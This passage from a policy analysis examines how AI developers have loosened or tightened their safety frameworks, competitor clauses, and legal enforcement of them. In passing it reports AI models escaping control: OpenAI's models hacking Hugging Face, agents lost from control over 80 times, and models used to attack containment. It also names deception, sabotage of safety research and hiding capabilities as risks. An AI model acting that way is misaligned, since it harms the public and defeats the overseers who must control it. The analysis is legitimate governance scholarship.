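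xAI's rule sets a numerical limit, which makes it easier to check than Google's "acceptable level" of risk. But a model that lied in 49 per cent of test cases would pass, so the limit offers very little protection. xAI's final framework was tighter than its draft because the draft had required almost nothing of the models xAI was then building.

### How much do shared pressures explain?

The companies' revisions are most alike on self-replication. Anthropic turned its threshold into a checkpoint in October 2024, Google removed its own in February 2025, and OpenAI made a similar change in April. The peculiarities of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit are unlikely to explain three similar changes in six months. The companies may have reached the same technical judgment or copied one another. Google's framework cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so these decisions weren't independent.

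Politics also influenced the timing. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris. Google released version 2.0 the week before the Paris summit (Semafor, *Google releases new AI safety framework*, 2025), and Meta and xAI published their frameworks within days of the summit. This deadline explains why the texts appeared together, but not why Google replaced "would" with "may".

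Persuasion is the clearest counterexample. OpenAI removed it from its framework in April 2025, and Google added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) attributed the addition to Google's own research. The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, covers the same risk and may also have contributed. Competition alone would not have led two direct rivals to make opposite changes.

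The shared explanation is stronger for commitments to pause. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave themselves more discretion over pausing between February 2025 and February 2026, despite having different owners and boards. Anthropic kept its firm commitment for a year after Google softened its own, so its structure or leadership may have slowed the change, but neither prevented it. Pressure from rivals may explain these revisions, but they still weakened the commitments.

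### How did the public find out?

| Change | Date | Direction | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI drops its benefit status | By May 2024 | Looser | Found by journalists |
| Google's framework 2.0 | February 2025 | Mixed | Announced without a marked-up comparison |
| Google's AI Principles | February 2025 | Looser | New text announced; the press reported the deletions |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Mixed | Announced with a change log |
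| Anthropic's RSP 2.2 | May 2025 | Looser | Announced with a marked-up comparison |
| Meta's position on open release | July 2025 | Unclear | Public letter |
| xAI's final framework | August 2025 | Tighter | Published after a missed deadline |
| Google's framework 3.0 | September 2025 | Mixed | Announced without a marked-up comparison |
| Anthropic's RSP 3.0 | February 2026 | Looser on pausing, tighter on reporting | Announced and explained, without a marked-up comparison |
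| Google's framework 3.1 | April 2026 | Mostly tighter | Note added to an old post; short list of changes |

Anthropic has the best record of the five companies in documenting its revisions, although it provided no marked-up comparison for its largest one. Google publishes every version and lists the earlier ones, so readers can compare them. But its lists of changes are poor guides to what it loosened. Google recorded under "Updates and changes" in version 2.0 that it had repaired a link to its AI Principles, but not that a hold had become optional. The list for version 3.1 includes the new glossary among its six entries, but omits the change from updating the framework every year to reviewing it. It also omits that Google may now choose safeguards after a model reaches a threshold.

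## What happens when a safety rule depends on what competitors do?

Rivals affect a developer's safety framework most directly when its rules mention them. Some competitor clauses let a company lower its safeguards because a rival is careless. Others require more of the company because a rival is careful or because no rival is close behind. OpenAI's 2018 Charter has a clause of the second kind, which promises to stop competing with a careful project and assist it. The competitor clauses in early safety frameworks mostly allowed companies to do less.

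### Clauses that lower a standard

Anthropic's 2023 policy had a narrow exception. According to GovAI, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" if AI could help stop it. One example was a "clearly bad actor" scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary competitor with poor security wouldn't have qualified.

In October 2024 Anthropic put a much wider exception in a footnote, covering any developer that "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If a commercial rival had trained a model that could help amateurs make chemical weapons and guarded it badly, Anthropic would have had to keep its own safeguards under the 2023 wording but could have lowered them under the 2024 wording.

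Anthropic's changelog describes eleven notable changes from that October. The wider exception isn't among them, though the same entry reaffirms the pause commitment. Of all the competitor clauses, this one comes closest to legalistic hollowing, because the promise kept its name and main wording while a footnote released the company from it in a far more likely situation. In exchange, Anthropic would have had to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate, which wouldn't have protected a model.

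OpenAI introduced its own clause in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), the company may adjust the safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. The adjustment applies only to the same area of capability, and OpenAI must meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
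- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism at the time, and Fortune (2025) singled out the line "we may adjust our requirements". The clause's conditions make it stricter than that line suggests, but it is also broader than the OpenAI summary that contained the line. The summary mentioned only a rival that "releases" a dangerous system. The framework also applies when a rival develops one without releasing it, which is much harder for an outsider to confirm.

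OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly, when its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and public evidence of how well they are protected. None of the three conditions applies to that judgement. The comparison might become public when OpenAI publishes its reasoning for a major release, unless OpenAI redacts it.

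Google and Meta built comparisons with competitors into their ordinary assessments. If Google's security matches its rivals', the company can treat that as a reason to accept weaker security than it recommends. Meta's duty to stop covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a plain reading, that duty would lapse once another developer's model offered the same ability.

| Provision | Trigger | Who judges | What the company must disclose or do | Does the old rule return? |
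|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate | No provision for it |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Announce the adjustment and support its claim to be more protective | Not expressly |
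| Google, 2025 | Existing security is adequate, for example because it matches rivals' | Google | There is no waiver to announce | Perhaps, if rivals improve |
| Meta, 2025 | Other models make the same catastrophe possible | Meta | There is no waiver to announce | Only if those models become unavailable |

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival may partly restore the old rule. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and a rival's fell to 40 while OpenAI's were at 90. OpenAI could lower its own to 41 if its other conditions were met. If the rival then improved to 70, OpenAI would have to raise its own above 70, but not back to 90. Real safeguards don't fit on a single scale, so OpenAI would have plenty of room to argue about whose were stronger.

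### Clauses that raise a standard

In version 3.0, Anthropic reversed its exception. As GovAI explains, the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did less. For the most dangerous models, it now starts from weaker safeguards and promises more only if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix to the policy sets out three scenarios, two of which concern "highly capable" models, those past Anthropic's threshold for AI research.

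| Scenario | Evidence needed | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
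| A competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" of a significant improvement that Anthropic could make at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic judges all three scenarios itself, and the appendix doesn't require it to announce when one begins or ends.

The most likely situation falls between the first two scenarios. Suppose Anthropic and one rival are both about to build a highly capable model, and the rival's safeguards are weak or unknown. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and the second doesn't apply because Anthropic lacks strong evidence that the rival is careful. Even if four competitors had excellent safeguards, a fifth with poor ones would release Anthropic from the duty to match them. Anthropic has said only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases.

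Under Anthropic's older policy, doubt about a model's abilities triggered stricter safeguards. Under the appendix, Anthropic now has no duty to delay if it can't establish what its rivals are doing. By contrast, OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has fallen short.

Anthropic can also leave the first scenario more easily than it can enter it. The duty begins only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. Anthropic based its November 2026 announcement about its research threshold partly on models it expected to build, so it may "imminently develop" a highly capable one. But with OpenAI and Google also at the frontier, it would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same.

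The third scenario could have practical effects sooner. In November, OpenAI described using teams of its strongest models to attack its own containment system and try to reach the live internet. Anthropic has promised to make a serious effort to match this if it works significantly better than Anthropic's equivalent and costs about the same. GovAI thinks this kind of promise supports a "race to the top" and encourages other companies to copy it. Such a promise should work best for safeguards that companies describe publicly, since a developer can't match a measure it doesn't know about.

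### The case for depending on rivals

Anthropic's case for these changes rests on a collective-action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The danger to society comes from all advanced AI systems together.
2. A company that pauses removes only its own contribution.
3. If its rivals continue, it falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy.
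4. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace.
5. A pause by one careful company could therefore leave the world less safe, so it should promise only what it can justify whatever the others do.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third depends on how long the pause lasts and how much of the safety research requires the newest models. A company that stopped for two years might well become irrelevant, but one that stopped for six weeks probably wouldn't. The argument is much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short delay, and Anthropic gave up its firm commitment to both.

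The fourth step is a forecast. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Preparing early has some advantages. If a company waited until its rule was about to stop a valuable model, it would look as though it was changing the rule for money. GovAI also notes Anthropic's claim that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could have forced it to pause.

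GovAI accepts that the collective-action problem is real, but concludes that a company that believes only regulation can solve it should campaign hard for regulation. In early 2026, GovAI thought Anthropic was doing less than its own reasoning implied it should. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented legislative proposals on the pace of frontier development, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

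### Why marginal risk can mislead

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds, given the models that others have already released. Measuring it is sensible because if anyone can already download a model that gives dangerous instructions, one company's refusal to give them may protect very few people.

A safety rule that counts only the risk a developer adds to what its competitors already create can fail when every developer follows it. Suppose a particular catastrophe needs only one unguarded model, and that having at least one on the market creates a 4 per cent chance of it each year. If five developers each sell an unguarded model and only one then adds perfect safeguards, the risk is still 4 per cent. Each can truthfully report that its marginal risk is zero, although together they create all of the risk and could remove it if they all added perfect safeguards. In practice, an extra unguarded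 model would probably add some risk by giving attackers another chance, but each developer's share could still look much smaller than the total.

A rival with weaker safeguards also makes one of OpenAI's conditions easier to meet. The rival raises the existing level of risk, so OpenAI can more easily conclude that lowering its own safeguards won't add much. OpenAI must still stay more protective than the rival, but that minimum drops if the rival's safeguards keep getting weaker.

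Anthropic's main response is disclosure. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must cover four subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how much the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

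The last item is weaker than the duty in the 2024 footnote, because it requires Anthropic to report its advocacy rather than "invest significantly" in it. But the board and the trust can now veto a report that relies heavily on marginal risk. Executives who played down the role of marginal risk to avoid that vote would still have to publish the comparison.

### Can a company judge its own exemption?

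When a developer decides whether a rival has been careless, it has a stake in the answer. GovAI warned that Anthropic's old exception would have given the company an incentive to argue that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't. Any clause that lowers a standard creates the same incentive.

The companies also know little about one another's private safeguards. Anthropic admits in its appendix that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether a scenario applies. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement, OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

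That statement makes it hard for OpenAI to use its own clause in good faith. OpenAI can see when a rival releases a dangerous model and can test the public version for jailbreaks, but it can't inspect the rival's internal monitoring or protection against theft. If OpenAI takes "rigorously confirm" seriously, it will rarely be able to lower its standards. The same shortage of evidence will usually mean that Anthropic has no duty to raise its own standards.

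### How mutual waivers unravel

Even honest mistakes can end a pair of safety rules that depend on each other. Suppose two developers each keep a safety rule unless they judge that the other has dropped its own. Both review this at the same regular intervals, and at each review each developer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the other has dropped its rule. A developer that drops its rule never restores it.

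Both rules survive one review if neither developer makes the mistake:

0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or about 90 per cent

Ten reviews involve twenty separate judgements, so the chance that both rules survive them all is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36 per cent

There is therefore a 64 per cent chance that at least one developer waives its rule by mistake. The other can then correctly observe that its rival has dropped the rule and drop its own, which makes the first developer's false belief true. If five developers make errors at the same rate, the chance that all of them keep their rules through ten reviews is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent.

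Mistakes would be rarer if an independent checker had to verify the trigger before a developer could waive its rule. If the checker caught nine out of ten false alarms, each developer's error rate would fall from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

A return clause would instead make mistakes temporary. If the developers discover any mistaken waiver and restore both rules before each new review, only mistakes at the latest review matter.

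| Arrangement | Both rules in force after 10 reviews | After 50 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent waivers, no checker | 36% | 0.6% |
| Permanent waivers, independent checker | 90% | 61% |
| Rules return before each review, no checker | 90% | 90% |
| Rules return, independent checker | 99% | 99% |

After ten reviews, the checker and the return clause look equally good. Over a longer period the return clause does better, because even rare mistakes add up when waivers are permanent. But restoring a rule can't undo what a developer did during the few months the rule was suspended, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

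The numbers are invented, and real errors wouldn't be independent, because one false rumour about a lab could mislead all its rivals. A checker would also delay some justified waivers, which would disadvantage the more careful company. Still, the example shows what is missing from the clauses in the table above that lower a standard. None requires an outsider to confirm the trigger, and none clearly restores the full original rule.

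OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rivals would help if they adopted it too. Two developers can't each be more protective than the other, so they couldn't keep citing each other's lapses to justify weakening their own safeguards. The condition offers less protection against a rival that has made no such promise.

An independent checker would need access to more than one company. METR has already reviewed confidential material from Anthropic and signed an agreement with OpenAI, so this is conceivable. A common measure of capability would be harder to establish. OpenAI proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the best basis for shared thresholds, used alongside other tests. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between labs. The scores also don't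 reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI published. Even a shared measure of capability wouldn't show whether a rival had kept its safeguards.

### Might a pause have changed what others did?

GovAI questions the collective-action argument's assumption that one company's decision to stop would not change how rivals and governments behave. If a company gave up revenue because it thought its models were too dangerous, the loss would make its warning believable. The warning might lead governments to act, which would ease the problem that made pausing look futile. GovAI doubts that a company would have the same effect by calling the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report while defending the model's release.

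But a pause could also backfire. A developer may go a long time without being able to prove that its model is safe or convince others that it is dangerous. If it paused during that time, it could look alarmist and lose customers and staff to rivals. A leading company may also be more persuasive when it asks for a general slowdown, because nobody can accuse it of asking only because it is losing.

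The outcome would depend on the evidence the company could show and on the politics at the time, so it is hard to write a good pause rule years in advance. But a company could still make a more limited promise. Anthropic, for example, could have committed to a short delay with a fixed end, during which it would publish its evidence and ask governments and rivals to respond. That would have preserved much of the warning while limiting the competitive disadvantage.

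OpenAI's pause in September 2026 is partial evidence that a company can stop without a guarantee from its rivals. OpenAI reported "a real competitive cost" and cited the experience in its call for shared standards. But it was responding to its own security incidents, so the pause wasn't a clean test of whether voluntary restraint can persuade others.

### Has any company used these clauses?

No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause to lower its safeguards. Anthropic replaced its 2024 exception in February 2026 without announcing that it had used it. OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to invoke one with Astra that September, but it justified that release on the grounds that its safeguards were sufficient. In November, it cited its own safety standards as the reason for holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

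The lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used its formal clause, because using it without telling the public would break the framework. It is weaker evidence that rivals' conduct has not affected other decisions, because Google and Meta could rely on comparisons with rivals without declaring a waiver, and OpenAI's advisers can consider the existing level of risk in any release decision.

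No public case clearly shows Anthropic using its stricter clauses either. The company delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks in 2026. InfoCom reports that Anthropic described the decision as independent of any safety incidents, but the report doesn't connect it to the scenarios in the appendix. Anthropic can choose to delay training even when none of those scenarios applies, so the delay alone doesn't show that one did.

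## Can anyone outside a company enforce its commitments or stop a revision?

A company can usually change its own safety commitments. Anthropic's board can rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) after consulting the trust, and OpenAI's leadership can rewrite the Preparedness Framework. The terms OpenAI agreed to with two attorneys general in 2025 are a rare exception, because the company can't end them by itself.

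Outsiders can intervene in several ways, including through new AI laws, shareholder suits and charity law. Whether these can prevent a company from hollowing out its commitments depends on what they enforce. A law that fixes the content of a commitment limits how far a company can revise it, while one that only requires the company to follow its current text punishes breaches but lets the company change the text first.

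### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage.

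The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the use of models inside the company. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. The law doesn't set a threshold or require any particular safeguard.

Under the rule on revisions, a developer that makes "a material modification" to its framework must publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days." It must also review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate."

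Take the invented rule that a company may not release a dangerous model until outside testers have failed for thirty days to defeat its safeguards. If the rule is part of the company's SB 53 framework, the law would apply like this:

| What the company does | Does it break SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Releases the model after ten days of testing, without changing the rule | Yes |
| Replaces the thirty days with "appropriately mitigated", releases the model the next day, and publishes the new text and its reasons three weeks later | Probably not |
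| Makes the same change but never gives reasons | Yes, if the change is material |
| Claims thirty days of testing after only ten | Yes, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith |
| Withdraws the whole framework | Yes |

In the second case, the public might not see the new rule until after the model was on sale. By the day of release, the company must summarise its risk assessments and the other steps it took under its framework, which would give some earlier clues. But nobody can reject the change, even if the company justifies it poorly.

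SB 53 therefore requires a developer to keep a framework but doesn't stop it from removing the framework's substance. The duty to give reasons is still an improvement. In October 2024 Anthropic widened its competitor clause in a footnote and left this out of its changelog, and in April 2025 OpenAI narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models while describing the change as "more detail". A developer would have to publicly justify a material change like either of these to a framework covered by SB 53.

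Only California's attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Lawmakers cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for these duties, takes in $1 million about every 17½ hours. Repeated breaches could cost more, but the law doesn't define what counts as one violation.

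The protection for whistleblowers may matter more than the fines, because outsiders will rarely discover on their own that a company skipped an internal test. If staff who handle serious safety risks have reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the law, it can't punish them for telling the attorney general.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, but it describes the launch as "activating the associated safeguards".

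OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment before the company uses a model with High cyber capability at large scale internally. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project alleged that some of them were missing and argued that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California's law.

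OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked this autonomy, so the company was confident it had complied.

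That reading makes the safeguards depend on something OpenAI can't measure well. Long-range autonomy is one of the framework's research categories, which have no thresholds, and OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test for it. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This makes OpenAI's confidence harder to accept, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was capable of long-range autonomy.

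OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode similarly criticised the company for neither admitting a breach nor updating its plan first, and he didn't find the wording ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law demands so little. He said a company can adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

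The attorney general's office wouldn't say whether it was investigating. No official ruling on the allegation appears to have followed, so it is unclear whether a developer can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on the day a rule first applies. If it can, companies will protect themselves from SB 53 better by using vague wording than by complying carefully.

### Why Anthropic has two frameworks

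GovAI notes that Anthropic keeps a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its statutory obligations. One practical reason is that the RSP no longer covers everything the law does. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model helping with nuclear or radiological weapons, or carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision. Version 3.0 of the RSP has no threshold for any of these.

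Keeping the voluntary RSP separate from the compliance framework also lets Anthropic promise more in the RSP than it would want a court to enforce, and revise it without having to meet the legal deadline for publishing its reasons. But readers may assume that the RSP, the better-known document, is legally binding. If the compliance framework is Anthropic's only "frontier AI framework" under SB 53, the company could break a promise in the RSP without owing a penalty for failing to follow its framework.

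The attorney general could dispute that, and the wording of SB 53 allows either position. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, and the RSP fits this definition whatever Anthropic calls it. Anthropic could answer that the law requires one published framework and that it has designated another document.

The RSP has some legal force because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the compliance framework. Anthropic can't safely claim to follow a rule in the RSP while ignoring it. But if it drops the rule and announces the change honestly, as it did with the pause commitment, the state can't use the ban to enforce the old rule.

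OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its 30-day deadline for explaining changes, which matches the one in SB 53, applies to the Frontier Governance Framework but not to the Preparedness Framework. A future dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex might therefore begin with an argument about which document the law covers.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers replaced much of the original text with that of California's SB 53 but kept several of their own provisions. The final act will therefore probably treat revisions much as SB 53 does. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones,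 down from $10 million and $30 million.

New York's most important addition may be an office in its Department of Financial Services. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that this office can make rules. It could therefore add detail as models change, without waiting for new legislation. Its power to restrict companies' revisions will depend on the rules it adopts and how courts interpret its authority.

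Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits instead. Audits address a weakness in SB 53, because an auditor with access to internal records can find a breach that no employee reports. They do less to stop revisions. An auditor who measures a company against its own framework has to use the version in force, so a company can weaken a rule and still pass if it followed the proper procedure.

The European Union goes furthest in dictating what safety commitments must contain. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of their own policies. They can show that they comply by following the July 2025 code of practice, which requires a safety framework covering four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that revises its framework must record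 how and why, and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

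After OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, European rules helped bring the subject back through the Frontier Governance Framework. But OpenAI set no capability levels for manipulation, and the European code largely leaves developers to define their own levels and decide how much risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge those choices, whereas California's attorney general can't challenge a framework under SB 53 merely because it is weak.

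The code is also voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do.

### California's suit against OpenAI

States can also use older laws that don't depend on a company's framework. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community that a court can order someone to end, and that the company violated California's Unfair Competition Law.

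The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of failing to "comply with its own internal policies", but the public nuisance claim doesn't depend on that accusation. If the state proves that the testing endangered the public, it may not matter whether OpenAI followed its rules or had lawfully loosened them.

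Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a court ordered OpenAI to test its models in a particular way, OpenAI couldn't change that requirement alone. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the state.

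The case also shows how much enforcement depends on information. The state began with an investigation and a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described as part of a broader inquiry into cyber incidents. In the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of every incident. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that on the day it sued, his office was still asking anyone with relevant information to come forward.

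### What can shareholders enforce?

Only shareholders can sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against its purpose, and Delaware, where both OpenAI's business and Anthropic are incorporated, also requires a minimum stake. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the company's shares. If it is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2 per cent. For Anthropic, valued at $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, the difference is enormous:

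2% × $1.75 trillion = $35 billion

Before Anthropic listed, shareholders would have needed a 2% stake to sue. Now $2 million in shares is enough. NPR estimates that the average Anthropic employee has nearly $44 million in equity, about 22 times that amount, although options and unvested shares might not count. OpenAI hasn't listed, so plaintiffs would still need 2% of its shares, worth about $25 billion at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion.

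Such a case would be much harder to win than to bring. Directors meet the balancing duty if their decision is informed, they have no personal interest in it, and it isn't one that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. A board that loosens a safety framework after carefully discussing competition would probably meet that standard. The duty also concerns the purpose in the company's certificate, so a shareholder can't use it to enforce individual promises in the RSP.

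Shareholders can't easily stop the directors from changing a company's purpose. Delaware law normally requires the board to propose such an amendment and a majority of the voting shares to approve it. At Anthropic, the founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, so public investors probably couldn't block an amendment by themselves.

Securities law protects investors from being misled. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration document, which includes the prospectus, contains a materially false statement or omits a fact that makes it misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic's registration document misdescribed the trust's powers, for example, and the share price fell when the truth emerged, investors could seek damages.

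This gives a listed company a strong reason to describe its constraints accurately, but not to keep them. If a statement was true when investors bought, a later change to the policy doesn't make it false. Damages also depend on investors' losses. Suppose Anthropic overstated a safeguard, and when the public learned it was weak, the share price rose because investors expected faster releases. Shareholders would have no loss to recover, even though the public would be in more danger.

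### Why Musk lost

Musk's case against OpenAI was the most ambitious private attempt to undo a revision. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, and accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaking a charitable trust and enriching themselves by moving to a for-profit structure, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and reverse the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

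After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* lists the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk had filed the federal case in August 2024, so the first claim failed if the harm came before August 2021, and the second if it came before August 2022. He argued that he hadn't understood the full extent of the change until 2023, but the jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

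The verdict therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI's changes were lawful, as Musk pointed out. But he is wrong to treat the alleged theft as beyond question. OpenAI argued that his donations came with no promise that it would remain a nonprofit, and that he had pushed for a for-profit arm himself. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit entity formed with Microsoft, but the court didn't have to decide whether they were right.

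Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, but it isn't clear that he has. The appeal described in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) is in a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

Time limits on lawsuits make gradual changes especially hard to challenge. A donor who sued over the capped-profit company in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit still controlled everything and would receive the excess profits. A donor who waited until the caps were gone could be years too late to challenge the step that made it possible to remove them. Each new step may give rise to a new claim, but a court might then compare the latest change with the position just before it rather than with the original promise.

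### Does enforcement tempt companies to promise less?

When a company writes its own rules but faces penalties for breaking them, its lawyers have reason to prefer vague rules, which are harder to break. For example, promising thirty days of testing creates a legal risk that promising "appropriate" testing doesn't. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports this concern, since OpenAI's defence relied on ambiguity in its framework.

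SB 53's penalties are probably too small to have this effect alone. Suppose a company sees a 10 per cent chance that it will break a precise promise, and a 50 per cent chance that the state would then win the maximum penalty:

0.10 × 0.50 × $1 million = $50,000

No large developer would abandon an important safety rule to save $50,000. Suits for deception are a greater worry. In his complaint, Bonta uses OpenAI's public assurances against it and wants the company to give up profits. A lawyer who reads it might well advise a developer to give fewer assurances.

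The timing of the revisions doesn't fit the theory very well. Google made its hold on development optional in February 2025 and OpenAI rewrote its release rule that April, months before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment nearly eight weeks after the law took effect, but it had supported the bill and already had a separate compliance framework to limit its legal exposure. Enforcement may explain why companies write separate compliance documents and why those documents are cautious, but it explains much less about why companies loosened their main policies.

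Promising less can also be honest. GovAI considers three choices that Anthropic had if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use its exemption, or drop the promise openly and add other measures. It prefers the last, but worries that other companies will copy the weaker commitment without adding the reports and goals that Anthropic introduced to compensate.

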